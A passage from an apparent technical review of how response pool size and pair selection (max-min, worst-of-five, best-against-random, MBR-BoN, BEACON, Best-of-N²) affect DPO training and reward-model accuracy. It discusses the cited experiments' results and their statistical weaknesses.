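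A modified version of the argument could still be right. If the policy quickly learns to tell the two responses apart, their log-ratios will separate, and the pair will lose weight in later updates. With β = 0.01, the value used for this model, the weight halves once the chosen response's log-ratio has risen by about 110 nats relative to the rejected one's. In an answer of several hundred tokens, that takes only a small change per token. The training curves fit this explanation. The loss reached lower values as n rose from 5 to 400, and among six pairings that all used the highest-scoring response as chosen, the loss was lowest when the rejected response was the lowest-scoring one.

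Xiao and colleagues interpret the low training loss as a sign of memorisation, which it often is, but they trained for only one pass. Each pair's loss was calculated before the model had trained on that pair, so the model must have been separating chosen from rejected responses on prompts it had not yet seen. The pairs were easy, perhaps too easy for the model to learn much about the difference between a good answer and an ordinary one.

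Using the lowest-scoring of 400 responses as the rejected one may teach the model little, because the policy produces such text only about once in 400 attempts. The response may be stuck in a loop, cut off, or written in the wrong language. Training can lower the loss by making such text even rarer while hardly changing the model's everyday answers. A rejected response at μ or μ−σ is much closer to what the model usually writes, so lowering its probability affects ordinary output. Reading a few hundred of the lowest-scoring responses would be a quick way to check this explanation.

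Huang and Goyal (2025) offer some indirect support in *DCRM*. They divided each pair's difference in reward by the distance between its two texts, measured by word-level edits and by the reference model's probabilities. Across their training sets, the average of this ratio correlated at 0.59 with the improvement on AlpacaEval, compared with 0.43 for the difference in reward alone. They also re-selected pairs from existing pools of five responses to maximise the ratio. The new pairs had a somewhat smaller reward gap than max-min pairs, but their texts were more alike, and models trained on them did better. A very bad response tends to differ from a good one in many ways, most of which don't help the student.

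The evidence that very poor rejected responses do harm is mixed. Tsai and colleagues raised the minimum gap between chosen and rejected ratings from 1 to 5 on a scale of 0 to 6. The average rating of the rejected responses fell from 3.70 to 0.92, but the win rate stayed between 36.6% and 39.0% with no trend. The comparison is hard to interpret because the number of pairs also dropped, from about 149,000 to 1,800. A response that a judge rates close to zero may also be less unusual than the worst of several hundred. Still, the result makes it doubtful that bad rejected responses are harmful in general.

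### Best of n against worst of 5

Xiao and colleagues turned their findings into a rule. The chosen response is still the best of all n samples, but the rejected response is the worst of five samples picked at random from the n. At n = 5 this is the same as the max-min rule, and as n grows only the chosen response changes.

Under this rule, the win rates of all four models rose as n went from 5 to 200, though in some cases more slowly towards the end. Only Llama-3-8B-Instruct dipped slightly at 200 samples, after peaking at 100. Its performance also rose and then levelled off when a Skywork reward model replaced ArmoRM, so the pattern does not depend on one scorer.

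If scores are normally distributed, the worst of five is a poor stand-in for μ−2σ, although they describe it as one. The lowest of five responses scores μ−1.16σ on average and falls below μ−2σ only 11% of the time. A developer would need about 27 samples for the expected minimum to reach μ−2σ. Taking the worst of five is much closer to rejecting at μ−σ, which did about as well as μ−2σ in the 400-sample experiment (48.27% against 49.09%). It probably works because it avoids the extreme low end, and two standard deviations may not be special.

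By the same arithmetic, the plain max-min rule with 20 samples could be a workable option that takes less compute, because it produces pairs at about ±1.87σ, near the μ+2σ and μ−2σ pairing that did best in the grid. It scored 46.88%, compared with 48.18% and 50.71% for the grid's pairing with 200 and 400 samples. Some of that difference may be real, because the lowest of 20 varies from prompt to prompt and sometimes lands in the extreme tail. But 20 samples for each UltraFeedback prompt require about 1.3 million responses, compared with about 26 million for 400 samples.

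Xiao and colleagues also ran Llama-3-8B-Instruct on four academic tests to check for side effects, and the number of samples made almost no difference. Accuracy on GSM8K, which contains school mathematics problems, was 76.9% after training with five samples and 77.3% with 200. On the science questions of ARC it was 61.4% both times, up from 57.3% before preference training, and on TruthfulQA it fell from 40.6% to 39.7%. So the extra samples did not damage the model, and any improvement they brought was in qualities that a judge model rewards.

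### How large the gain is

The answer depends on which five-sample run is the baseline. Meng and colleagues had already published a result for the same student, scorer and training method. The table compares it with the results of Xiao and colleagues and includes a second test, Arena-Hard, which has 500 mostly technical prompts.

| DPO run on Llama-3-8B-Instruct | n | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
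| Meng and colleagues, max-min | 5 | 48.2% | 35.2% |
| Xiao and colleagues, max-min | 5 | 45.2% | – |
| Xiao and colleagues, max-min | 400 | 42.0% | 34.5% |
| Xiao and colleagues, highest against μ−2σ | 400 | 49.1% | 37.3% |

The new pairing gains 7 points over the paper's own max-min run with 400 samples, but that is a weak baseline, because five samples take less compute and score higher. The gain is 3.9 points over the paper's own five-sample run and 0.9 points over the published one, in both cases with eighty times as many samples. The 49.1% figure comes from the μ−2σ pairing and, judging by the numbers, not from the worst-of-5 rule that the paper recommends.

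The two runs with five samples followed nearly the same recipe but ended 3 points apart, perhaps partly because of tuning. Meng and colleagues searched over learning rates and values of β for each training method, while Xiao and colleagues list one setting for each student. The two groups also sampled the test answers at different temperatures, 0.9 and 0.8.

Some of the decline at large n could be a tuning effect, because the sweep used fixed settings and the best β or learning rate for mild pairs may not be the best for extreme ones. Changing either setting can affect results more than anything varied in the sweep. In *LSC-DPO* (2026), raising β from 0.01 to 0.1 cut the AlpacaEval 2 win rate of a DPO-trained model from 19.2% to 8.7%. Meng and colleagues raised Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 38.8% to 53.7% by changing only the learning rate of their method, SimPO, though at the higher learning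 rate the model lost about 20 points on school mathematics.

Random variation is the other concern, because Xiao and colleagues report only one training run per dataset, without error bars. Meng and colleagues put the standard deviation of the raw win rate at about 1.4 points for models in this range, but that includes only variation from the test, not from training. As a rough guide to training variation, *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model using DPO with five random seeds and found a standard deviation of 2.3 points on GSM8K.

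The experiments also accidentally repeat one test, which pairs the responses closest to μ+2σ and μ−2σ. These responses should be about equally good whether the developer draws 200 or 400 samples, because more samples only bring them closer to the target scores. Yet the pairing gave 48.18% with 200 samples and 50.71% with 400. If a fresh set of near-equivalent pairs can change the result by 2.5 points, a lead of 0.9 points over the published baseline means very little. Picking the best of 21 pairings also inflates the winner's score somewhat, because the scores are noisy, although finding the same winner on several models reduces that concern. The penalty for using the lowest-scoring response as the rejected one is better supported, at 5 points with 200 samples and 7 and 11 points with 400.

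*Revisiting Self-Play Preference Optimization* (2025), which came out a few months later, still pairs the highest- and lowest-scoring responses and cites earlier work for the view that five samples are enough.

### Sweeps at small n

The biggest gains in the max-min experiment came below n = 5, but other recipes don't always produce them. Tsai and colleagues tried 1, 3, 5 and 7 samples per prompt with Direct Nash Optimization, a form of DPO that alternates between sampling new responses and training on them. After three rounds, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct had win rates of 44.90%, 45.96%, 43.90% and 44.15%, respectively. GPT-4o was both the judge and the opponent, so these win rates are not comparable with those of Xiao and colleagues.

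The recipe explains much of the flat result. Every pool also contained an answer written by GPT-4o, so even a single sample from the student could be compared with a good response. GPT-4o rated all the candidates from 0 to 6, any response rated at least 5 could be chosen, and each of those was paired with every response rated sufficiently lower. The average rating of the chosen responses was therefore between 5.8 and 5.9 at every sample count, close to the top of the scale. Extra samples produced more pairs (6,733 with one sample, 68,819 with seven) but not better chosen responses, at least by GPT-4o's ratings. Having ten times as many pairs made no visible difference, but each result again comes from a single run.

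*Sample-efficient Personalization of Large Language Model Alignment with Multidimensional User Preference Data* (2026) tested pools of 2, 4, 8 and 16 candidates in a method that adapts a model to an individual user. It kept the number of preference queries and the DPO settings fixed. Performance improved at first, but the gains shrank as the pool grew.

### Xwin-LM: from 32 to 64 candidates

Ni, Hu and colleagues (2024) had reported diminishing returns from larger pools a year earlier in *Xwin-LM*, using models based on Llama 2. Their fine-tuned 70-billion-parameter model wrote 64 responses to each of 96,277 prompts, and a reward model of the same size, trained on GPT-4's preferences, ranked them. The gains for a 7-billion-parameter model trained on these data flattened out at around 32 candidates, and going from 32 to 64 added only 0.23 points of win rate.

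This sweep used rejection sampling fine-tuning instead of DPO, so the student was fine-tuned on the top-ranked response alone, as in ordinary supervised training. Because there was no rejected response, the result is not evidence for or against the decline under the max-min rule. It concerns only the value of a better chosen response. The candidates also came from a teacher, a model ten times the student's size.

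The normal model predicts a small gain. The expected maximum rises from 2.07 standard deviations at n = 32 to 2.34 at n = 64, so doubling n increases the best response's lead over an average one by 13%. On AlpacaEval's 805 questions, 0.23 points is about two answers. The test was the original AlpacaEval, which has no length control and uses GPT-4 to compare a model with the much older text-davinci-003. The 7-billion-parameter model reached win rates of almost 90%, at which the standard error is about 1.1 points, so the true effect of the doubling could be zero or several times the measured gain.

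In the next stage, Ni and colleagues did use DPO, and they varied the rejected response. The chosen response was always the top-ranked of the 64, while the rejected one was ranked 8, 16, 32, 48 or 64. Rank 32 gave the best result. Performance fell on either side of it, but less when the rejected response was too poor than when it was too good.

They had expected rank 32 to work best, because its average score was closest to that of the student's own answers. They reasoned that a model should learn from the best available response while correcting the mistakes it makes most often. By the same logic, they used rank 20 for the 13-billion-parameter model and rank 8 for the largest one, whose own answers were better.

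Both projects found that the worst of a large pool makes a poor rejected response, although they used different students, scorers and sources of text. They disagree about what should replace it. In the pool of 64, rank 32, the middle, did better than rank 48, which is at roughly μ−0.6σ. When a student samples its own responses, its typical answer is at μ by definition, so the reasoning of Ni and colleagues would favour μ there as well. But in the 400-sample experiment, μ was level with μ−2σ in one column and 3.9 points behind it in the other.

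Ni and colleagues also measured how much room for improvement remains after training on selected responses. They compared the win rate of a single response with that of the best of 64, as chosen by the reward model, before and after preference training. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the single-response win rate rose by 7.41 points over the whole process, while the best-of-64 win rate rose by only 1.05. After DPO, a single response was nearly as good as the best of 64 had been at the start. They concluded that training mostly makes a model produce reliably what it could already produce occasionally. The old AlpacaEval may exaggerate the difference, because a model that already wins nine comparisons in ten has little room to raise its score. If the conclusion holds, a larger n can help only by improving the best response in the pool, and that improvement is very slow by 32 candidates.

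## Training a reward model on best-of-n pairs

The sample budget affects what a model learns even when the scores contain no errors. Pukdee and colleagues isolate this effect by assuming a selector that always picks the best of n responses. They use the pairs to train a reward model with the Bradley-Terry loss, whereas the previous experiments trained a policy. They then measure the reward model's accuracy, the share of test pairs it orders correctly.

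### The reward that the pairs imply

One artificial case has an exact solution. The developer draws n responses, keeps the best as the chosen response, and draws the rejected response separately from the same model. Write $P(y)$ for the probability that the model writes response $y$, and $P_n(y)$ for the probability that best-of-n selection returns it. A pair with $y$ chosen and $y'$ rejected then appears with a frequency proportional to $P_n(y)P(y')$, and the reverse pair with a frequency proportional to $P_n(y')P(y)$. When these two responses meet, the odds that $y$ is the chosen one are

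$$\frac{P_n(y)\,P(y')}{P_n(y')\,P(y)}$$

The Bradley-Terry model sets the logarithm of these odds equal to the difference in reward. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, training therefore arrives at

$$r(y) = \log \frac{P_n(y)}{P(y)} + c$$

where $c$ depends only on the prompt. The fraction is the best-of-n weight $nF^{n-1}$, so the learned reward is $(n-1)\log F$ plus a constant. Since the quantile $F$ rises with true quality, the learned reward ranks every two responses correctly.

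The reward model does not recover how much better one response is than another, because $F$ depends only on rank. For two given ranks, n determines how strong the predicted preference is. For a response at the 90th percentile against one at the median, the reward model would predict a 64% chance of winning at n = 2, 91% at n = 5 and more than 99.9% at n = 16, even though the selector would prefer the better response every time.

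These percentages stay below 100% because the separately drawn response sometimes beats the best of n. That happens in one in n + 1 pairs, which is a third of pairs at n = 2 and 6% at n = 16. So this way of making pairs produces label errors even with a perfect selector.

### Taking both responses from one pool

Developers normally take the rejected response from the same n candidates, using either a random one of the remaining n − 1 (best-against-random) or the worst one (best-against-worst, the max-min rule). With a perfect selector, the chosen response is then always the better one, so for any two responses the odds that the better one is chosen are infinite. A perfectly flexible model could keep lowering its loss by widening every reward margin. The formula therefore no longer determines what the model learns, which depends instead on whatever limits its rewards, such as its architecture.

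For models with bounded rewards, Pukdee and colleagues prove that the learned margins approach those of the artificial case as n grows. Removing the winner from a large pool hardly changes the distribution of a random draw from the rest. For best-against-random pairs, the mean squared difference in margins shrinks at least as fast as $1/(n-1)$.

Best-against-worst pairs approach a different target, the log-ratio of the best-of-n distribution to the worst-of-n distribution, which by the same reasoning as before equals $(n-1)\log\frac{F}{1-F}$ plus a constant. The proof gives exponential convergence, but the rate depends on how likely the model is to write the single best and the single worst response. If each had a probability of one in a million, each extra sample would multiply the bound by 0.999999. For long texts, the theorem guarantees very little at any practical n.

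Each extra sample widens the margin between responses at the 90th and 99th percentiles by 0.10 under the best-against-random target and by 2.40 under the best-against-worst target. Between the 10th percentile and the median, the margin grows by 1.61 and 2.20 respectively. A reward model trained on best-against-random pairs therefore has small margins among the best responses, which it has to tell apart when a developer uses it to select from a large pool.

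### Why larger margins can cost coverage

A reward model trained on a finite number of pairs only estimates its target. It still orders two responses correctly if its error in their reward difference is smaller than the true margin. Margins grow linearly with n, so with a larger n the ordering stays correct under larger errors.

The size of the errors depends partly on which responses the dataset compares. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, an earlier paper by the same team, measure this with a quantity they call connectivity. In the slightly more general form that they use for best-of-n pairs, it is

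$$\lambda = \inf_{f,g} \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{train}}\big[(\Delta f - \Delta g)^2\big]}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{test}}\big[(\Delta f - \Delta g)^2\big]}$$

Here $f$ and $g$ are any two different reward functions the model could learn, and $\Delta f$ is the difference between the rewards $f$ gives to the two responses in a pair. If two functions agree on almost all training pairs but disagree on the test pairs, $\lambda$ is small, and the training data offer little basis for choosing between them.

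To see how n changes the coverage, suppose a model gives only four answers to a prompt, A, B, C and D, ranked from best to worst and all equally likely. The table gives the share of training pairs that compare each combination of two answers, excluding draws in which both are the same.

| Compared answers | n = 2 | Best-against-random, n = 5 | Best-against-random, n = 16 | Best-against-worst, n = 5 | Best-against-worst, n = 16 |
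|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 16.7% | 26.1% | 33.0% | 2.9% | 0.002% |
| A and C | 16.7% | 26.1% | 33.0% | 17.6% | 1.0% |
| A and D | 16.7% | 26.1% | 33.0% | 55.9% | 98.0% |
| B and C | 16.7% | 9.7% | 0.4% | 2.9% | 0.002% |
| B and D | 16.7% | 9.7% | 0.4% | 17.6% | 1.0% |
| C and D | 16.7% | 2.2% | 0.001% | 2.9% | 0.002% |

At n = 2, all six pairs of answers are compared equally often. By n = 16, best-against-random almost always compares A with one of the other three answers, and best-against-worst almost always compares A with D. In a dataset of 2,048 pairs at n = 16, about nine would compare B with C under best-against-random, and probably none would under best-against-worst.

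Pukdee and colleagues combine margin and connectivity in a lower bound on accuracy. Setting aside test pairs whose quantiles are too close together, the share of misordered pairs is at most proportional to

$$\frac{C(m)}{n^2\,\lambda}$$

where $C(m)$ falls as the number of pairs $m$ grows. The $n^2$ comes from the larger margins and pulls the error down, while a falling $\lambda$ pushes it up. With few pairs $C(m)$ is large and the help from $n^2$ matters more. With many pairs the model can already order most responses, and extra margin adds little.

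How quickly connectivity $\lambda$ falls is less certain than the bound suggests. For a separately drawn reject, Pukdee and colleagues prove a lower bound on $\lambda$ that shrinks exponentially in n. Their upper bound includes a term that does not shrink with n, so connectivity can fall exponentially but need not. In the simplest setting, where each response's score can vary independently, connectivity is the Fiedler value of the comparison graph, a standard measure of how well connected a graph is. When responses are equally likely, a star, in which every comparison includes the same response, has half the Fiedler value of a graph with comparisons spread evenly over all pairs, which is a modest loss. If every comparison is between the same two responses, the others are unconnected and the Fiedler value is zero.

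The star has another weakness, which the Fiedler value doesn't capture. If A wins every comparison with B and every comparison with C, those results don't show whether B is better than C. A real reward model can partly overcome this because it scores a response by its features, and a feature that separates A from C may also separate B from C.

Pukdee and colleagues had already measured margin and connectivity on real data in the earlier paper. They trained reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four public datasets and tested them on prompts from UltraFeedback. The SHP dataset had the smallest average margin (8.8) but the highest connectivity, and its model reached 78.4% accuracy. Two datasets with more safety-related comparisons had margins above 10 but much lower connectivity, and their models reached only 74.0% and 74.8%. UltraFeedback's own training pairs had the largest margin and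 the second-highest connectivity, and their model did best, at 82.2%. The datasets also differ in topic and labelling, so the effects of margin and connectivity can't be separated here, but ranking the datasets by margin alone would not have given the observed order of accuracy.

### Does a smaller n ever win?

In a synthetic experiment by Pukdee and colleagues, the best n depended on the number of training pairs. They created 16 random items, each of which served as both a prompt and a possible response, and used a small neural network to define the true reward. They then trained a network of the same shape on pairs whose rejected responses were drawn separately, repeating each setting with 20 random seeds. With few pairs, larger n gave higher accuracy. From 8,192 pairs on, n = 2 matched or beat the larger values, and at 131,072 pairs it was up to 10 points ahead of n = 8.

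Sixteen prompts with 16 responses each allow only 1,920 different comparisons. A dataset of 8,192 pairs is more than four times that size, and one of 131,072 pairs is about 68 times that size. No dataset of free-form text comes close to covering its possible comparisons. Drawing the rejected responses separately also made n = 2 look worse at small m than it would in practice, because about a third of its pairs had reversed labels, compared with 9% at n = 8.

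For a more realistic test, they sampled answers to UltraFeedback prompts from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and treated the scores of the reward model Skywork-Reward-V2 as the truth. The new reward model was a single linear layer on top of a frozen copy of Llama. Skywork's scores determined both the selection and the test labels, so the selector made no errors by definition. Larger n again helped when there were few pairs. Training on 2,048 pairs at n = 16 gave the same accuracy as training on 8,192 pairs at n = 2, but required twice as many responses (32,768 rather than 16,384).

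As the number of pairs grew, small n came to perform as well as large n, but never better. Connectivity fell as n increased, as predicted, but with no visible harm. Pukdee and colleagues suggest that performance on the test pairs, which were not spread evenly over all responses, may depend less on connectivity. Another reason could be that the linear layer has only a few thousand parameters, which may not need a wide range of comparisons to fit. Best-against-worst pairs worked better than best-against-random pairs when data were scarce and about equally well when data were plentiful. Responses from Gemma, Qwen and Ministral models gave the same broad pattern, with more variation between runs at small m.

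### When labels are the scarce resource

Based on these results, Pukdee and colleagues advise using a large n when labels are scarce. When labels are cheap, they advise using a small n and generating more pairs with the saved compute. This advice depends on what counts as one label. They note that an annotator may find it easy to pick the best of several images. For text, they propose a knockout tournament, which they say requires at most $\log_2 n$ pairwise comparisons, or four for n = 16.

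The tournament has four rounds at n = 16 and takes n − 1 comparisons, or 15, because every response except the winner has to lose once. Collecting 2,048 pairs at n = 16 therefore takes 30,720 human judgements, while 8,192 pairs at n = 2 take 8,192 and give the same accuracy. Small n then requires fewer labels as well as fewer generated responses. Using an automatic scorer changes little, since it has to score every response once, which means 32,768 responses at n = 16 and 16,384 at n = 2. The case for a large n is strongest when picking the best of many responses takes about as much effort as picking the better of two, or when the developer has few prompts.

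### Changing where the responses come from

Raising n widens all margins together, but a developer can also widen particular margins by changing the model that the responses are sampled from. The margin is $(n-1)\log\frac{F}{F'}$, where $F$ and $F'$ are the quantiles of the better and worse responses. Pukdee and colleagues call $F - F'$, the share of the model's responses that lie between the two, their between-mass. Suppose a harmful answer sits at the 10th percentile and an acceptable one at the 20th. The margin then grows by 0.69 for each extra sample. If the developer samples from a model that writes mediocre answers more often, so that the acceptable answer moves up to the 40th percentile while the harmful one stays at the 10th, the margin grows by 1.39 per sample. The same between-mass adds less higher in the distribution, and a tenth of the responses between the 90th percentile and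 the top adds only 0.11 per sample.

To test the idea, they changed how often responses from a chosen 30-percentile band of scores entered the pool. Their acceptance rule implies that the band's share rose from 30% to about 68% when they favoured it and fell to about 8% when they avoided it. They then made 512 best-against-random pairs at n = 4, trained a reward model on each version, and averaged the results over 10 seeds.

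- **Safety (PKU-SafeRLHF).** Adding low-scoring responses gave the clearest improvement, and adding high-scoring ones substantially reduced accuracy. Mediocre responses lie between harmful and acceptable ones, so this is what between-mass predicts.
- **Reasoning (GSM8K).** Removing middling responses helped and adding high-scoring ones hurt. Most responses already scored around 25, close to the correct answers in the test pairs, while the wrong answers averaged around 15.
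- **General prompts (UltraFeedback).** Adding responses in the middle or near the top mostly lowered accuracy, and thinning out the same region raised it.

The safety result is the most convincing. For reasoning, Pukdee and colleagues had recommended concentrating responses on near-correct but imperfect solutions, and reconciling that with a gain from removing the middle takes some interpretation. The reasoning test was also selective. Skywork's scores often didn't match whether an answer was correct, so the researchers kept only pairs in which the correct answer scored at least 2 points higher than the wrong one.

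### West-of-N, with a selector that makes mistakes

Two years earlier, Pace and colleagues had trained reward models on best-against-worst pairs chosen by an imperfect selector. They trained a preference model on half of a set of human comparisons and used it to pick the best and worst of 64 sampled responses to each prompt in the other half. They then trained a new reward model on an equal mix of human pairs and selected pairs. The table shows their results for summaries of Reddit posts. The last column gives the win rate, which is how often a separate judge model, trained on held-out human preferences, rated the new reward model's top-scoring response out of 64 above a single response.

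| Training pairs | Accuracy on human labels | Win rate of best of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Half of the human data | 70.9% | 85.2% |
| Plus two responses per prompt, labelled by the selector | 70.2% | 85.0% |
| Plus best-against-random | 69.5% | 87.0% |
| Plus best-against-worst | 72.5% | 90.4% |

At n = 2 the selector has to label every pair, including the close ones, and its mistakes made the reward model slightly worse. The gains then increased with n up to 64, the largest value tested, with no sign of overoptimisation. The best gain in accuracy across the datasets was about 2.3 points, compared with about 1 point from doubling the human data.

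Their results on random rejects differ from those of Pukdee and colleagues, who found that rejecting a random response worked nearly as well as rejecting the worst one when data were plentiful. Label errors could explain the difference. In the normal model with equal variances, about 9% of best-against-random pairs at n = 64 are in the wrong order, compared with roughly 0.1% of best-against-worst pairs. The best-against-random model still chose better summaries than the original model did, even though its accuracy on human pairs fell, so accuracy on existing pairs does not reliably predict how well a reward model selects.

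Pace and colleagues also offer a guarantee. If the selector's estimated preference probability is never wrong by more than $\epsilon$, the chance that a best-against-worst pair is in the right order approaches at least $1 - 2\epsilon$ as n grows. The condition has to hold for every possible pair, so the guarantee does not cover a reward model that fails badly on unusual responses.

The human pairs in the mix may also have protected the reward model from the loss of coverage. They compare responses that weren't selected for being extreme, so they cover the middle of the comparison graph, which best-against-worst pairs leave out. Pace and colleagues did not test this.

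### From a better reward model to a better policy

Pukdee and colleagues did not train a policy, and they leave open how their findings would carry over to one. Pace and colleagues trained policies by reinforcement learning and found that the improved reward model also led to higher policy win rates. Those runs used 64 samples, so they do not show how the policy would change with n.

The comparison graph suggests a possible reason for the decline that Xiao and colleagues saw when they applied the max-min rule to hundreds of samples. At n = 400, almost no pair contains an ordinary response, so the pairs give DPO no information about which of two ordinary responses is better. They got better results by rejecting a less extreme response, which fits this explanation but also several others.

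In *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, Han, Goyal and Ma (2026) give more direct evidence that coverage matters for a policy. They study which pairs from a large pool a developer should send for labelling when responses are cheap and human labels are expensive. Under simplifying assumptions, they prove upper and lower bounds on how far a DPO-trained policy falls short of the best possible one. Both bounds shrink in proportion to $1/m$ and depend on the same measure of how well the labelled pairs cover the differences that matter to the policy. When each response's score is a separate free parameter, the comparison graph has to connect all the responses to a prompt, or some differences stay unknown however many labels the developer buys.

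Han and colleagues then used this measure to choose pairs. They had 175 film-review prompts with eight responses each, and chose one pair per prompt. Training GPT-2-large on these pairs gave a better trade-off between reward and divergence than training it on arbitrary pairs. In a larger test, they selected 80,400 or 96,480 of the 160,800 pairs in a public dialogue dataset and trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on them. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, the model's answers beat the dataset's chosen responses more often than when it was trained on the same number of arbitrary pairs. They picked all the pairs before seeing any labels and did not compare their method with the max-min rule.

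## Spending the budget on better selection instead of more samples

Sampling more than about 20 responses per prompt brings little improvement and can do harm. A developer can instead use a better method for picking a pair from the candidates, or a better scorer. Some of these methods reduce random scoring errors, while others reduce the consistent biases that DPO can learn.

### MBR-BoN: favouring typical responses

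Jinnai, Morimura and colleagues (2024), in *Regularized Best-of-N Sampling with Minimum Bayes Risk Objective for Language Model Alignment*, combine best-of-n with minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding, a method from machine translation that picks the output most similar to the other samples. Their method, MBR-BoN, has four steps:

1. Sample n responses and score each one with the reward model.
2. Turn each response into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and calculate the cosine similarity $U$ between every two responses.
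3. Average each response's similarity to the whole sample.
4. Pick the response with the highest value of

$$r(x,y) + \frac{\gamma}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} U(y, y_j)$$

With $\gamma = 0$ this is ordinary best-of-n, and with a very large $\gamma$ the score no longer matters. Suppose one response scores 3.0 and has an average similarity of 0.5, while another scores 2.6 and has an average similarity of 0.8. With $\gamma = 2$ the totals are 4.0 and 4.2, so this selects the second response.

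The added term lowers the scores of outliers because average similarity is highest in the middle of the sample. Jinnai and colleagues drew 128 responses to each of 1,000 instructions and found a correlation of −0.85 between average similarity and distance from the centre, measured along the ten main dimensions of the embeddings. A response's log-probability had almost no correlation with that distance. Reward models tend to fail on unusual text, so the term penalises responses that get a top score because of some oddity.

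MBR-BoN penalizes any answer that differs from the other samples, including an unusually good one. If nearly all the samples make the same mistake, it penalizes the correct answer. It also doesn't remove a reward-model bias that affects typical responses. Random errors in the reward score do less damage, but only because the score has less influence on the choice.

For the DPO test, Jinnai and colleagues sampled 128 responses per instruction from a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. They picked the chosen response with either plain best-of-n or MBR-BoN, and in both cases rejected the lowest-scoring response. An OpenAssistant reward model scored the responses, and a stronger one, Eurus, served as the gold model. Over three training runs, the policies trained on MBR-BoN pairs had higher average gold scores than those trained on best-of-n pairs. Both did significantly better than policies trained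 on pairs of random responses, whose gold scores were 1140.0 on general instructions, 1556.9 on helpfulness prompts and 433.3 on harmlessness prompts. The paper plots the other scores without listing them. GPT-4o, as a second judge, gave broadly the same results.

The weight $\gamma$ needs tuning. For selection at run time, Jinnai and colleagues tuned it against Eurus, which also graded the results. For the OpenAssistant scorer they chose $\gamma = 20$, the largest value they tried. Ten prompts were enough to find a good weight, but the developer still needs a better scorer for those ten. MBR-BoN helps most when the scorer used for selection is poor. The OpenAssistant model's rankings had a correlation of only 0.40 with those of Eurus. In a run-time test where the scorer's correlation with the gold model was 0.66, MBR-BoN had little or no advantage.

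Comparing the responses added little time at n = 128, although Yu and colleagues call the method impractical because the number of comparisons grows with the square of n. Computing the similarities took 2 seconds per prompt, and generating the responses took 134. Faster generation software would narrow that difference.

### BEACON: stopping when another sample isn't worth it

A fixed n spends as much on a prompt with near-identical answers as on one where quality varies widely. Wan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *BEACON*, choose the number of samples separately for each prompt:

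1. Draw three responses and score them, which is the minimum for estimating the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$ of the prompt's scores.
2. Calculate how far the best score so far lies above the mean, $t = (r_{\text{best}} - \mu)/s$.
3. Look up the expected gain from further sampling in a precomputed table, and compare it with the cost $c$ of one sample.
4. If the gain is larger, draw another response, update $\mu$ and $s$, and return to step 2. Otherwise, or at a maximum n, stop.

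The table takes into account that $\mu$ and $s$ are only estimates. If they were known exactly and scores were normal, one more draw would raise the best score by an average of

$$s\,\big[\varphi(t) - t\,(1-\Phi(t))\big]$$

where $\varphi$ is the standard normal density. With $c = 0.1$ and $s = 1$, sampling should stop once the best score is 0.90 standard deviations above the mean, which takes 5.4 draws on average. With $s = 3$ the threshold rises to 1.44 standard deviations, and reaching it takes about 13 draws.

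BEACON relies on the same scores as best-of-n, so it reduces neither random error nor bias. An answer that the scorer badly overrates ends the search early. Noise also makes $s$ larger, so further sampling looks more valuable than it is. In the normal model with equal variances, only half of any gain in score is a gain in quality, so a developer who cares about quality should double $c$.

When responses were selected at run time, Qwen2.5-7B with a 70-billion-parameter reward model reached a 33.5% win rate on AlpacaEval 2 with an average of 7.8 samples, only 2.5 percentage points below the 36.0% it reached with a fixed 32 samples.

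The DPO experiment used the same Qwen model and 7,500 competition mathematics problems. Over seven rounds, Wan and colleagues sampled new responses, paired the highest- and lowest-scoring ones, and trained for two passes. One version always drew 16 samples, while BEACON drew between 3 and 16. The two versions had comparable accuracy on a separate set of 500 problems. BEACON drew fewer samples on average as training went on, presumably because the model's answers became more consistent.

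However, the two versions didn't use the same scores. The fixed-n version used the raw scores, but for BEACON, Wan and colleagues doubled a positive score if the final answer was correct and halved it if the answer was wrong, with the reverse for negative scores. A correct and a wrong answer that both scored 4 would end up at 8 and 2. BEACON's pairs were therefore chosen partly using an answer key, which could have made up for a loss from drawing fewer samples. The experiment also lacks a run with a small fixed n. Given how little other experiments gained beyond five samples, drawing five or eight every time might have done as well.

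### Best-of-N² pairing: a large gap between similar texts

The ratio of reward gap to textual distance that Huang and Goyal use, called the distance-calibrated reward margin (DCRM), has the formula

$$\text{DCRM} = \frac{\sigma(r_w - r_l) - 0.5}{d_{\text{edit}} + d_{\text{prob}} + 1}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $r_w - r_l$ is the difference in reward between the chosen and rejected responses. The edit distance $d_{\text{edit}}$ counts the token insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into the other. The last term, $d_{\text{prob}}$, is the absolute difference between the two responses' log-probabilities under the reference model.

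Best-of-N² pairing calculates this value for every possible pair in an existing pool and keeps the pair with the highest. It needs no new samples or scores, and five responses from one model give only ten pairs to compare. For Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, it cut the average edit distance from 434 to 356 and the average difference in log-probability from 120 to 64, while the reward gap shrank only from 0.042 to 0.036.

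The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval after DPO training, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Each row compares two ways of pairing the same five responses.

| Student | Source of responses | Max-min rule | Best-of-N² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Student | 22.36% | 22.41% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Mistral-7B | 15.49% | 17.42% |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | Student | 22.80% | 24.77% |
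| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | Mistral-7B | 19.43% | 21.73% |

Three of the four gains are about 2 points, not much more than the test's sampling error, though all four are in the same direction. On Arena-Hard, the difference in the first comparison was small and in the opposite direction (16.67% against 16.07%).

It is less clear that the formula works for the reason Huang and Goyal give. Dropping the edit distance for Llama 2 raised the AlpacaEval result to 24.04%, although Arena-Hard fell. They also had GPT-4o-mini name the three main differences between the responses in 200 pairs from each dataset. The share of differences that were relevant and favoured the chosen response went from 43.25% to 44.83% for Llama 3.2's own responses and from 41.83% to 41.50% for Llama 2's. With 600 judgements per dataset, either change could be due to chance. The reward gap is clearly essential, since without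 it the Llama 2 result fell to 14.81%.

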